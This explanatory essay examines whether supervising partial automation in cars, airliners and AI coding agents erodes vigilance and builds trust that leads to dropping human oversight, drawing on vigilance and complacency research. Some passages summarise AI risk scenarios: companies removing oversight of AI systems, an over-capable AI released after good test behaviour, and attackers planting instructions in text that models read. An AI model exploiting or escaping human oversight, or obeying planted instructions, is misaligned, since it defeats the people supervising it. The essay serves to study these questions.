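# Does supervising automation lead people to accept full autonomy? Evidence from driving and aviation

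## Supervised and unsupervised automation, and the on-ramp hypothesis

Supervised automation does a task while a person must watch it and step in when needed. For example, a car steers itself along a motorway while the driver watches the road, or an autopilot flies an airliner while two pilots watch the instruments. With unsupervised automation, such as a lift or a driverless taxi, nobody is required to watch the system or take over.

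Engineers and psychologists have long worried that people are bad at supervising machines that nearly always work. A newer worry concerns AI assistants, which write text or computer code and increasingly take actions on a user's behalf. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, the software engineer Addy Osmani describes six levels of independence for coding assistants. He says most people by default use what he calls supervised action, in which the assistant edits files or runs commands but asks before doing anything consequential. The on-ramp hypothesis is that this kind of supervised use builds unwarranted trust, which then makes people readier to let such systems run alone. Cars and aircraft are the obvious places to test it because people have supervised automation there for much longer.

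### Who has to watch, and who has to take over

The standard vocabulary for cars comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. It published a summary table of driving automation in 2014, and SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) is a later revision. The scale runs from level 0 to level 5. The levels mostly specify who must watch the road and who must take over when something goes wrong, rather than how sophisticated the car is.

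| Level | Who must watch the road | Who must take over | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Blind-spot warning |
| 1 | Driver | Driver | Cruise control that keeps a distance |
| 2 | Driver | Driver, at any moment, with or without a warning | Steering and speed control in a traffic jam |
| 3 | Car | Driver, when the car asks | Mercedes Drive Pilot |
| 4 | Car | Car, within set places and conditions | Waymo's robotaxis |
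| 5 | Car | Car, everywhere a person could drive | None in service |

At level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed at the same time. The driver may have nothing to do with their hands or feet for long stretches, but is still driving. According to a chart in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), drivers at levels 0 to 2 "must constantly supervise these support features". Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a level 2 system, despite its name. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* uses traffic jam assistance as its example of level 2, a feature that follows the car ahead and stays in the lane on a congested freeway.

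Level 3 automation is neither supervised nor unsupervised, because the driver can stop watching but has to stay available. AGI Friday's *Levels of Autonomy*, a newsletter post, explains that at level 2 the driver decides when to take over, while at level 3 the car alerts the driver, who can read a book in the meantime. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, an article in a truckers' magazine, reported that Mercedes' Drive Pilot was the only system above level 2 that consumers could buy, and that Mercedes had authorization for it only on certain roads in California and Nevada.

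A robotaxi, a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver, is a level 4 system. Within the area and conditions its operator has set, the car handles its own failures. When a Waymo can't resolve a situation, it stops safely and requests human help, but nobody inside has a duty to notice the problem or take the wheel.

An SAE level describes the driver's duty, which the driver may ignore. EVKX's *SAE Levels of Driving Automation* points out that a level 2 feature does not become level 3 because the driver looks away. It is then a supervised system that nobody is supervising, which is worse than either level used as intended. Levels also apply to features rather than whole cars, so one company can use closely related technology in both supervised and unsupervised systems. Tesla sells Full Self-Driving as a system that drivers must watch, and Land Line reports that in April 2025 the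 company announced it would use the same system for driverless robotaxis.

Although SAE numbers its levels of automation, it does not attach a particular order of market introduction to them, and a company can go straight to level 4. The on-ramp hypothesis raises the question of whether people who use level 2 gradually come to accept higher levels.

Airline crews also supervise automation, but in a more organised way than drivers do. The pilots enter a route into the flight computer and set the autopilot to follow it or to hold a chosen altitude, heading and speed, and the autopilot moves the controls. One pilot, the "pilot flying", manages the aircraft's path. The other, the "pilot monitoring", checks the instruments, usually works the radio and speaks up when something is wrong. A display shows the autopilot's mode, and both pilots are supposed to notice every change. If the autopilot disconnects,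 an alarm sounds and the pilot flying takes the controls. Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* lists the pilot's ability to cross-check instruments and procedures among the expert safeguards that many everyday users of AI lack. A driver supervises without a colleague, has little training in monitoring, and often has only a few seconds to act.

### The hypothesis in four premises

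Spelled out, the on-ramp hypothesis makes four claims:

1. Supervised use makes people watch the system less.
2. Supervised use raises people's trust above what the system's record warrants.
3. That trust carries over to systems with no supervisor.
4. So users, firms or regulators remove the supervisor sooner than they otherwise would.

None of the writers who come closest to the hypothesis states all four. The list combines arguments from writers who defended different parts of the hypothesis and often blamed different people or things.

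Trust and inattention reinforce each other. A driver who has stopped watching misses the moments when the car drifts towards a barrier and recovers, and his trust grows because he hasn't seen these mistakes. A supervised car's crash record is also easy to misread, because it reflects both the car and its driver. If a car goes a year without a crash because the driver grabbed the wheel four times, that year is poor evidence of what the car would have done alone.

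Without the word "unwarranted", this path would be one that people in the software industry recommend. In *agent autonomy*, a blog post on coding assistants, ashtom argues that trust must come before autonomy, and that AI should gain freedom the way new colleagues do, by proving its skill and judgment. That seems right, so long as the manager is checking the work. The on-ramp hypothesis is a claim about what happens when the checking declines but trust keeps growing.

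### Who has argued for it

The car version of the on-ramp hypothesis is older than the AI version. In 2018, Axios' *There are no such things as self-driving cars (yet)* warned that drivers grow comfortable with convenience features and then mistakenly believe that their car can drive itself. It also blamed names like Autopilot and ProPilot Assist. This complicates the hypothesis, because a driver might overrate the car before ever switching the feature on.

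The closest thing to a single statement of the on-ramp hypothesis for AI is a short story in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), a paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. The paper labels the story fictional and speculative. In it, AI systems first help with tasks like writing emails, and people get used to them. Human overseers check the output carefully at first, but after months or years without a correction, companies remove the oversight "in the name of efficiency". Later, companies give the systems vaguer goals, bank accounts and the power to hire and fire.

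That covers the fading checks and the missing supervisor, but the story never says that the companies trusted the systems too much when they dropped the checks. A long run without corrections could be a decent reason to check less. The paper names economic or national competition as the driving force. Trust helps the process along, but the companies might have dropped the checks without it.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher quoted on Simon Willison's link blog (Willison, 2025), says companies are wrong to treat the output of language models as reliable, particularly if an attacker can plant instructions in the text that a model reads. Because nothing goes wrong most of the time, he says, vendors and organisations gradually "lower their guard or skip human oversight entirely". Willison, a software developer, likens this to the organisational failure that some people partly blame for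 the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger. Rehberger describes decaying vigilance, unwarranted trust and the removal of the supervisor, all at the level of organisations. He says little about how trust in one system spreads to another.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make the fullest case for the first half of the path. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" when people supervise AI agents, meaning assistants that carry out many steps on their own. The user has to pursue a goal and police the assistant at once, approving prompt after prompt, until "approval fatigue" sets in and he stops reading what he approves. They add that skills fade with disuse, so the user becomes worse at catching errors as well as less inclined to look for them. The outcome they warn of differs from the on-ramp one because the supervisor stays in place and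 keeps clicking "approve" without understanding what the approval covers.

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, applies the story to a whole society. Over decades, automated cars and military robots get smarter and have fewer accidents, and the public concludes that smarter AI is safer AI. Because of that belief and the system's good behaviour in testing, researchers release an AI far more capable than any before it, with disastrous results. In Bostrom's scenario, the public is right to trust the cars, which really are safer, but wrong to extend that trust to a different kind of system. So a weaker hypothesis could hold even if drivers judged their own cars correctly.

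That carry-over step has the least support in the writing on AI. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) describes Bonnie Muir's 1980s model, in which trust in a machine grows in steps, broadens each time the machine shows competence, and drops when it fails. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists a related failure, in which a user's permission for one purpose gradually extends to others. Both describe expanding trust in, or authority for, a machine the person already uses. It is a further claim that someone who has supervised one system will accept another that nobody supervises.

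Other explanations for the last step don't require misplaced trust. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) predicts that decision-makers at every level will face pressure to reduce human involvement because machines will be more competitive. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines overreliance as trusting AI systems "beyond their actual capabilities", but separately describes competitive pressure that cuts human oversight. One interviewee in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* says that running the agents and paying people costs more than running the agents alone. Data Leverage Short Posts, a blog, describes how workers who use an assistant leave records of how they do the job, which the developer uses to train the next model until it needs less human input.

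### Trust, reliance and acceptance

People use "trust" to mean at least three things, and the hypothesis depends on distinguishing them. Trust itself is an attitude, the user's expectation that the system will do the task well, and researchers measure it by asking users. Reliance is what the user actually leaves to the system, which researchers measure by observing users. Acceptance is willingness to use, ride in, buy or permit a system.

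A commuter might think her car's partial automation is bad because it braked for a shadow last week, but still switch it on in slow traffic so she can text her manager. Her trust is low, but her reliance is high. She would turn down a ride in a robotaxi, so her acceptance of unsupervised cars is also low. Her neighbour might think the same system is excellent and be happy to take a robotaxi, but keep his eyes on the road because the car's attention reminder tells him to look up and locks him out if he ignores it too often. His trust and acceptance are high, but his reliance is low.

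So we cannot infer from a survey reporting high trust that drivers have stopped watching the road, or from footage of a driver texting that she trusts the car. The same problem will come up with AI assistants, and may be worse. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* argues that the usual theories of trust in machines may not fully explain how people behave with conversational AI, and that people's sense of gaining agency matters too. If that is right, people could hand over more and more work without their trust changing.

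### What would count against each premise

The claim that people watch the road less would be wrong if the same drivers watch it as much in their third month with a system as in their first week, and as much as they do when driving by hand. It would be weaker if the drivers who look away are the ones who always did, and who switch the system on because they want to text.

Rising trust with experience is not enough to show that supervised use makes people overtrust a system, since a good system deserves more trust. It is more useful to compare what users expect with how often the system fails (researchers call a match between the two calibrated trust). If experienced users' expectations are close to the real failure rate, and fall by about the right amount after a failure, supervised use is teaching people how reliable the system is. If people overrate the system just as badly before they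 ever use it, advertising is to blame.

Testing the carry-over claim requires comparing people who have supervised a system with similar people who have not. If the experienced group is no more willing to ride in a driverless car, or is less willing because it has seen the system's mistakes firsthand, the claim is wrong. People who buy partial automation probably already liked the idea of self-driving cars, so a simple comparison of owners with everyone else would prove little either way. It would be better to follow the same people from before their first drive, and better still to assign the cars at random.

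The final premise is the hardest to test because it includes a counterfactual, "sooner than they otherwise would". A firm that drops its supervisors after years of supervised use fits the hypothesis and the cost explanation equally well. It would count against the hypothesis if firms that never put customers through a supervised stage went unsupervised just as early, or if regulators gave permission based on separate safety data, regardless of how comfortable the public had become. It would also count against it if an industry supervised reliable automation for decades and still kept its supervisors, unless something else, such as a law or a union, required them.

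## The vigilance decrement: how attention falls while watching a machine

The claim that people watch a supervised system less could mean that a driver's attention fades over one long drive or over months of owning the car. Psychologists know far more about the single drive. Since the 1940s, they have studied the vigilance decrement, which is the decline in how well people detect rare signals during a single period of watching.

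Research on the vigilance decrement began with British airmen who watched radar screens for the blips of German submarines on long wartime patrols over the Bay of Biscay. The longer they watched, the more blips they missed, even though they were well trained and had every reason to try hard. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a book on the work of tank crews, recounts how the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

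### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth (1948) built a blank dial with a single pointer that moved round it one step per second. About a dozen times in each half hour, the pointer took a double step. Subjects spent two hours with only one task, spotting the double steps. They caught roughly 84% in the first half hour, 74% in the second, 73% in the third and 72% in the fourth.

Most of the loss came early, as it did in many later tasks. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the decline in those tasks was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. When the task is very demanding, the decline can appear within a few minutes.

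Mackworth also looked for ways to stop the decline. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or even remove it. Urging subjects to be especially attentive had no effect, which suggests that car manuals telling drivers to stay alert may not work either.

### Missing a signal or not reporting it

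A subject who doesn't report a double step may have missed it, or may have half-seen something and decided it was probably nothing. Signal detection theory, which researchers began applying to vigilance in the early 1960s, distinguishes these two cases.

Two overlapping bell curves show how strong the evidence looks to an observer, one when nothing has happened and the other when there is a real signal. Sensitivity is the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations. Response bias is how strong the evidence must look before she says "yes". If she starts to require stronger evidence, she reports fewer real signals and raises fewer false alarms, though her sensitivity stays the same.

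Researchers estimate sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), from the share of real signals the observer reports (hits) and the share of non-signals she wrongly reports (false alarms):

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.85) is about 1.04 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. Suppose an observer's hit rate falls from 0.85 to 0.70 during a watch. What that means depends on her false alarms:

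| | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 0.85 | 0.05 | 2.68 |
| Later, if false alarms stay the same | 0.70 | 0.05 | 2.17 |
| Later, if false alarms also fall | 0.70 | 0.02 | 2.58 |

An observer's hit rate might fall from 0.85 to 0.70 during a watch that she began with a false-alarm rate of 0.05. If her false-alarm rate stays at 0.05, she has become worse at telling signals from non-signals. If it falls to 0.02, most of the drop in hits comes from greater caution. At her original sensitivity of 2.68, a false-alarm rate of 0.02 would give a hit rate of about 0.73, so caution accounts for 11 or 12 of the 15 points she lost.

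Researchers have argued since 1963 about whether detection usually declines because observers become more cautious about reporting a signal or because they become less sensitive to it. Klein and Feltmate quote a 1977 survey by John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, who concluded that observers consistently become more cautious, that this often explains the whole decline, and that sensitivity drops by about 20% when it drops at all. A 1995 meta-analysis by Judi See and colleagues instead found a loss of sensitivity in the vast majority of 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies.

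In 2016 David Thomson and colleagues argued that much of this lost sensitivity was an illusion. Many modern vigilance tasks are so easy that people make almost no false alarms. If an observer who makes no false alarms becomes more cautious, her hits fall but her false alarms stay at zero, so the formula gives a lower sensitivity even if hers hasn't changed. The researchers asked people to watch a stream of words for four-legged animals, and for some people they added decoys, the names of creatures without four legs. When they compared responses to the four-legged animals with responses to the decoys alone, people still grew more cautious over time but showed no loss of sensitivity.

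That is a good reason to distrust older numbers, but Klein and Feltmate think it does not justify rejecting sensitivity loss in every task, and they seem right. In 2021 Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani avoided the problem by varying how strong the signals were. They found evidence of lower sensitivity, more caution and more lapses, in which the person fails to respond at all.

For the on-ramp hypothesis, the most interesting explanation of the caution comes from Angus Craig, who analysed 30 published studies in 1978. He argued that people start a watch expecting more signals than there are, report too many, and then bring their reports into line with the true rate. A driver who learns that her car rarely fails might likewise become slower to treat an odd movement as a failure. She would miss more failures, but her beliefs about the car would be more accurate.

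### Overload, underload and mind-wandering

Psychologists still disagree about why detection falls. The overload explanation, also called resource theory, is that watching for rare signals is hard work that uses up limited mental resources faster than the brain restores them. The underload explanation is that the work is so dull that people disengage. A closely related explanation is mind-wandering, in which attention drifts from the display to the person's own thoughts. The disagreement matters in practice because drivers need less to do if the problem is overload, but more if it is underload.

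Several findings favour the overload explanation. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that the decline is steeper when events come faster, even though the subject then has plenty to look at. People do worse when they can't predict when the next event will come, apparently because regular timing lets them rest between events. Performance doesn't decline on tasks that people have practised until they are automatic, which took several hundred trials in one experiment. People also describe vigilance tasks as stressful and tiring, which would be surprising if the decline came from having nothing to do.

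Other findings don't fit a simple overload account. In a series of experiments in the 1960s, Jack Adams and colleagues gave people between 6 and 36 sources to monitor, any of which could produce a signal at any moment. Their detection was far from perfect, but it declined little or not at all over several hours. Yet when another researcher had people watch three displays at once, the decline began with the first signal. Later work suggested that extra mental demand helps only up to a low level and makes things worse beyond it.

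Lapses in attention also fit poorly with the overload explanation. When another team applied McCarley and Yamani's method to data from a large online and laboratory study, the apparent loss of sensitivity disappeared and they found more frequent lapses instead. This is roughly what would happen if people's minds were wandering. In driving research, *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving*, from the Technical University of Munich, argues that monotony and passive monitoring can also cause a decline, without the effort that resource theory emphasises.

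Breaks would help whether the cause is boredom or effort, so the benefit of rest can't show which explanation is right. Klein and Feltmate conclude that no single explanation will cover everything and that several causes often work at once. Boredom and effort could easily both affect a driver on a motorway at night.

### Watching an automated system for failures

Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman (1996) studied a task closer to a pilot's work than watching Mackworth's pointer. They asked people to monitor an automated system that failed only once in a session. People were more likely to miss the failure if it came late than if it came early. They were also more likely to miss it when they had other tasks to do, a problem that researchers study separately as automation complacency.

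Testing people with a single failure is realistic, because a good autopilot may fail only once in a very long time. But each person either notices the failure or doesn't, so researchers can't calculate an individual's d′ or plot how that person's detection declines over time.

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, instead used many hazards. Participants spent 40 minutes in a driving simulator watching for hazards that the automation would fail to detect, while the car steered and kept its speed. Their detection rate fell steeply over the drive, and their reactions slowed. False alarms stayed about level, which suggests that participants lost sensitivity.

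The team then ran a larger version, which Rice University publicised in *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019). Sixty licensed drivers, mostly students and averaging just under 20 years old, gave up their phones and watches for a 40-minute simulated drive at 60 miles an hour along a straight, foggy country road. They did not need to touch the wheel or the pedals. Cars waited at the intersections, and the front end of about 1 in 19 stuck out 1.25 feet into the driver's lane. The automation could not detect these cars, so the driver had to press a button. Each car was visible for about a third of a second.

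The researchers split the drivers into four groups of 15. The waiting cars came every two seconds for half the drivers and every four seconds for the rest. Within each half, some drivers knew which side of the road the next car would be on and the others didn't.

All four groups got worse on average, and as with Mackworth's clock, the decline came early. The drivers' detection rate for dangerous cars was highest in the first ten minutes, then dropped and roughly levelled off. From the first ten minutes to the last, detection fell by 20% among drivers with fast, unpredictable cars and by 6% among those with slow, predictable ones.

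Greenlee and his co-authors took this as evidence for overload, because drivers with more to inspect did worse. Their data only partly support that. Resource theory predicts a steeper decline under harder conditions, but the differences in steepness were not statistically significant, perhaps because the groups were small. The data do show the uncontroversial point that drivers did worse throughout when the task was harder.

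Their evidence for lost sensitivity is also weaker than it looks. False alarms fell in this study as the drivers became more cautious about responding. The practice drive had primed them to respond often, because 10% of its cars were dangerous, compared with about 5% in the real drive. The researchers argued that this could explain the caution but not the drop in sensitivity. However, they measured sensitivity with an index called A′, which McCarley and colleagues showed in simulations published in 2021 falls when observers become more cautious, even if their true sensitivity hasn't changed. Some of the measured loss may therefore come from the index. The drivers still missed more hazards, which is just as dangerous if they saw the hazards but hesitated to respond.

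### How much of this happens on real roads

Drivers in the fast groups faced a hazard that the car had failed to detect about every 40 seconds. Real failures are much rarer, and people detect rare signals less often than common ones, so the simulator results may overstate how well real drivers would do. But most real hazards last longer than a third of a second, and people are much better at noticing signals that stay visible longer, up to about four seconds. These differences bias the results in opposite directions, so there is no sensible way to convert the 20% into a figure for motorway driving.

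Cabrall and colleagues (2016) reviewed experiments on driving vigilance and found "little overlap" between the classic vigilance decrement and the tasks that driving researchers used. They also found large differences in instructions and conditions between simulator and road experiments. A 2014 experiment by James Szalma and colleagues found no decline when people moved through a realistic three-dimensional scene, and some researchers have argued that dull displays are partly responsible for the decrement. Greenlee's team answered that their driving scenes were also three-dimensional and moving, and that detection still fell.

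The early simulator studies also lacked a comparison with ordinary driving. People get tired when they drive by hand too, and if their attention falls just as fast, the automation isn't to blame. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2024) made that comparison and found that drivers' vigilance declined more severely during automated driving (*Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*).

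Evidence from real roads now shows the same pattern. *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems* (Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues, 2024) used a detection task to measure drivers' vigilance in a Tesla, a Volvo, a Nissan and a Cadillac, with the automation on and off. According to *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring*, which summarises the study, vigilance declined more with partial automation than in manual driving. Vigilance also varied significantly between the four cars, so the design of the system matters as well as supervising it.

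Drivers who have nothing else to do may also fall asleep, which is a different problem from missing a signal while awake. Vogelpohl studied simulated driving at higher levels of automation, without secondary tasks, and estimated that up to half of drivers could be drowsy or nodding off after about 30 minutes. Drivers short of sleep reached that state after only about 15 minutes.

### Why a tired watcher is not a trusting one

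This is good evidence that people struggle to supervise a reliable machine for long, but much weaker evidence for the on-ramp hypothesis, which requires supervised use to change people lastingly. The decrement starts over with each watch, and rest reverses much of it. In a 1958 experiment by Herbert Jenkins, a 30-second pause every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. A driver who misses a hazard at the end of a two-hour drive may be fully alert the next morning, and these experiments don't show that she will supervise the car less well in her second month than in her first.

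The little evidence about repeated sessions suggests, if anything, that vigilance improves with practice. At a 1961 symposium, one researcher described subjects who practised a vigilance task from one day to the next and became more sensitive, detecting more signals with fewer false alarms. Drivers may not improve like that, since they get little feedback and their cars give them few failures to practise on. Still, the finding is a reason not to extrapolate a decline measured over two hours to a period of two years.

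The decrement also doesn't require trust in automation. The radar observers knew that a missed blip could mean a submarine getting through, and no machine was doing their job for them. Klein and Feltmate describe a 2019 comparison in which people's detection rate fell from about 80% to 70% over about twelve minutes of watching. The rate for jumping spiders, which had no automation to trust, fell from about 57% to 40%.

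*Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019) offers a more direct test because its participants had automation to rely on. For two hours, 131 people oversaw several simulated drones with the help of an automated aid, which was more reliable for some than for others. Accuracy on the harder surveillance task fell over time, especially when the aid was unreliable. Participants also came to rely on the aid less for that task. If growing trust had caused the decline, they should have relied on it more, and accuracy should have fallen most among those with the more reliable aid.

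The decrement could still feed unwarranted trust indirectly, since failures a driver doesn't notice can't lower her trust in the car. She may not realise she is missing anything. In the 2019 driving experiment, drivers in the harder conditions detected fewer dangerous cars but did not rate the work as more demanding than the other drivers did. The researchers raised the possibility that drivers can't tell when heavier monitoring demands are hurting their performance.

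## Automation complacency among pilots

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its risk of failure calls for, usually because other tasks compete for attention. Participants in most vigilance experiments had only one task, but an airline pilot has to talk to air traffic control, compare the fuel with the plan, reprogram the route around a storm, and monitor an autopilot that is almost certainly working. Pilots can't watch everything at once, so they often leave the autopilot unwatched for a while.

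Safety investigators tend to use "complacency" to mean a state of mind. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary reports from pilots about their own mistakes, defines it as self-satisfaction that may lead to poor vigilance "based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state" (quoted in Gawron, 2019, *Nothing Can Go Wrong*). Nobody can measure self-satisfaction from a flight recorder, so experimenters mostly measure behaviour, such as how often people look at the system or how many of its failures they catch. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) classed complacency as a kind of misuse, their term for relying too much on automation.

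Unlike the vigilance decrement, complacency doesn't require a long or dull watch. A complacent pilot may be wide awake and working hard on something else.

Complacency also differs from automation bias, which is following a machine's advice instead of seeking and weighing the evidence. *Flight Crew Reliance on Automation* (Wood, 2004), a review for the UK Civil Aviation Authority, describes research in which 19 of 20 experienced crews shut down an engine because of a false fire warning, although no other instrument indicated a fire. The same pilots said in questionnaires that a warning message alone would not be enough to convince them. They believed they had seen other evidence.

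### The 1993 experiments

Most later work builds on a result from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people ran a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They manually kept a drifting marker on a target and managed the fuel, while the computer monitored a set of gauges and corrected malfunctions. The computer sometimes missed a malfunction, and the person was supposed to notice and step in.

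The researchers defined reliability as the share of malfunctions that the computer caught. For some people it stayed at about 88% or about 56% throughout, and for others it switched between those two levels every ten minutes.

People whose computer varied in reliability caught about 82% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about 33% for people whose computer had constant reliability. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes under automation.

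In a second experiment, monitoring the gauges was the only task, and people caught nearly all the malfunctions whether or not the computer's reliability was constant. So the malfunctions weren't hard to see. People missed them in the first experiment because they were busy with the marker and the fuel, and because a computer with constant reliability did nothing to draw their attention back to the gauges.

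The researchers found that people neglect a machine that behaves consistently, though they may not think the machine is good. Some people in the constant-reliability condition had a computer that missed nearly half the malfunctions in every session, so the comparison doesn't quite show that people neglected a good computer because they trusted it.

The automation also missed one malfunction in eight, a far higher failure rate than would be accepted in an airliner. Molloy and Parasuraman's later experiment was more realistic in that respect, with one failure per session.

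### Experience and training

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it.

Gawron describes experiments in which Victor Riley had people sort characters into letters and numbers while correcting the random movements of a marker. They could switch on an automated aid for the sorting. Undergraduates were reluctant to use the aid, but those who did kept using it after it failed. In a follow-on experiment with pilots, a third kept using the aid throughout the period when it was failing.

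Training has had mixed results. Wood reports that neither teaching crews about automation bias nor teaching them to verify the automation reduced the number of problems they missed. Display prompts reminding them to check didn't help either. Crews did better when the event mattered more to the flight. They were more likely to notice that the aircraft had failed to level off at the right altitude than an error with a radio call during the cruise.

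Letting people experience automation failures seems to reduce complacency more than warning them, which is usually all car owners get, in a manual or on a screen. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey gave 24 people an automated aid for diagnosing faults in a simulated industrial process, and recorded how much of the relevant information each person checked before accepting a diagnosis. People who had experienced failures of the aid during training checked significantly more, though the training did not eliminate complacency.

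None of these experiments followed people for months. The closest is one by Nathan Bailey and Mark Scerbo (2008), in which people repeatedly did a simulated flight task while monitoring several displays for a single failure. Bhana reports in *Correlating Boredom Proneness and Automation Complacency in Modern Airline Pilots* that their monitoring got worse as they gained experience, in line with their familiarity with the system and their trust in it. The on-ramp hypothesis predicts this decline, though here it was observed only over laboratory sessions.

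### How failure-free use lowers attention

Parasuraman and Manzey also proposed a model that explains complacency and automation bias together. It starts from "complacency potential," a person's tendency to pay less attention to an automated system. This tendency depends on the person's attitudes, personality and current state, and on how reliable and consistent the system is.

Complacency does little harm until other tasks compete for the pilot's attention. Pilots with nothing else to do may well keep watching the instruments. If they are also dealing with a radio call and a change of runway, their attention moves away from the automated task. They may stop looking at the instruments, or look without taking in a reading that contradicts the automation. Either way, their idea of what the aircraft is doing goes out of date.

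The pilot makes an error only if the automation fails or gives bad advice while his attention is elsewhere. Most of the time the automation works, and he lands safely despite skipping a check. Repeated experiences like this lead to what psychologists call learned carelessness. His complacency potential rises, so he checks a little less on the next busy flight, again without consequences.

When pilots notice a failure, they trust the system less and go back to checking it, at least for a while. But this happens less often with more reliable systems. A pilot might fly hundreds of uneventful flights for each one that gives them a reason to be careful.

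This loop is the best-developed mechanism for the first two premises of the on-ramp hypothesis, since it carries over from one use to the next without any change in the machine. The evidence is stronger for its parts than for the whole loop. Experimenters have shown that competing tasks draw attention away and that failures during training restore some of it, but they have not observed the loop lowering working pilots' attention over years.

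The evidence on personality is weaker. Gawron describes a 2001 NASA experiment in which 40 undergraduates filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes to automation, then monitored an automated system while doing two manual tasks. Those who scored high for complacency did worse at monitoring, but they also did worse at one of the manual tasks. Complacency scores correlated at about 0.71 with scores on a questionnaire about everyday absent-mindedness, which covers lapses such as failing to notice signposts. The complacency questionnaire may therefore have identified people who miss things in general.

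### When checking less is the right decision

In 2000 Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that researchers had not shown that the operators they called complacent were making a mistake. An operator with several things to watch will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure happens, even if she divides her attention perfectly, so a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. To show complacency, researchers have to work out the best rate of checking and show that the operator checked less often than that.

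A simple model shows what the best rate depends on. Suppose that an operator checks a system every T seconds and that each check costs her c, in attention taken from other work. Her checks then cost c/T per second. The system fails at a rate of λ failures per second, and a failure does harm worth k for every second that it goes undetected. On average a failure happens halfway between two checks, so it lasts T/2 seconds before she finds it. The total cost per second is

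c/T + λkT/2

Checking more often raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is smallest when its derivative with respect to T is zero, so when −c/T² + λk/2 = 0, which gives

T = √(2c/λk)

If the system becomes 100 times more reliable, λ is 100 times smaller, and the best interval is 10 times longer.

Suppose a check takes one second of attention, and each second of an undetected failure is as bad as losing five seconds of attention. If the system fails once in 10 hours, or 36,000 seconds, the best interval between checks is √(2 × 36,000 / 5), which is 120 seconds. If it fails once in 1,000 hours, the best interval is 20 minutes.

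| Average time between failures | Best interval between checks | Average time before she detects a failure | Cost per hour, in seconds of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 2 minutes | 1 minute | 60 |
| 1,000 hours | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 6 |

The operator of the better system is right to check it less often, even though she takes ten times longer to notice a failure. After an accident, though, an investigator would find that she hadn't looked at the system for ten minutes, and might well call her complacent.

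By this standard, the learned carelessness in Parasuraman and Manzey's model could partly be sensible learning. A pilot who finds that a system hardly ever fails ought to check it less. But he has to estimate the failure rate, λ, from experience. If he has seen no failures in 1,000 hours, he can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about three per 1,000 hours. Even that assumes he was checking during those hours, because any failures he missed would make the system look more reliable than it is.

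### Why the formula fails in a car

The formula assumes that harm builds up steadily while a failure goes unnoticed, which is roughly true of a small fuel imbalance or a slight navigation error at cruising altitude. But a car at 70 miles an hour covers about 31 metres every second, and if the steering lets it drift, it can leave its lane in two or three seconds. The driver comes to no harm if he looks up in time, but may otherwise be killed.

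So suppose instead that a failure does no harm for d seconds and then causes a crash with a cost of L. If the driver looks at least every d seconds, he catches every failure, and there's no reason to look more often than that. If he waits longer, so that T is greater than d, he misses a fraction 1 − d/T of failures. His total cost per second is

c/T + λL(1 − d/T) = λL + (c − λLd)/T

If a look costs less than λLd, the total rises once T exceeds d, so he should look every d seconds. If a look costs more, the total keeps falling as T grows, so he shouldn't look at all.

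A driver should never look ten times less often because the car has become more reliable. Even if the car becomes 100 times more reliable, the best interval between glances is still a few seconds, unless watching is now pointless and the car no longer needs a supervisor. A driver who gradually spaces out his glances as he gets used to the car is using a strategy that makes sense for slow failures. At every stage in between, he would be better off either watching properly or not watching at all.

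Pilots can also have little time to respond when they are close to the ground, but airline pilots at 35,000 feet usually have much more time than a driver on a motorway. Their behaviour during the cruise is therefore poor evidence that drivers could safely do the same.

### Whether complacency explains anything

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made a more basic criticism in 2004, arguing that complacency is a folk model, a familiar word that renames a problem without explaining it. An investigator learns that a crew didn't notice a failure, concludes that the crew was complacent, and then cites the unnoticed failure as evidence. Nothing could prove him wrong, and because the word doesn't refer to any definite mechanism, he can apply it to almost any accident.

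Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers can measure trust, mental workload and situation awareness (knowing what is going on around you) separately from performance, and can use them to make predictions that could turn out false.

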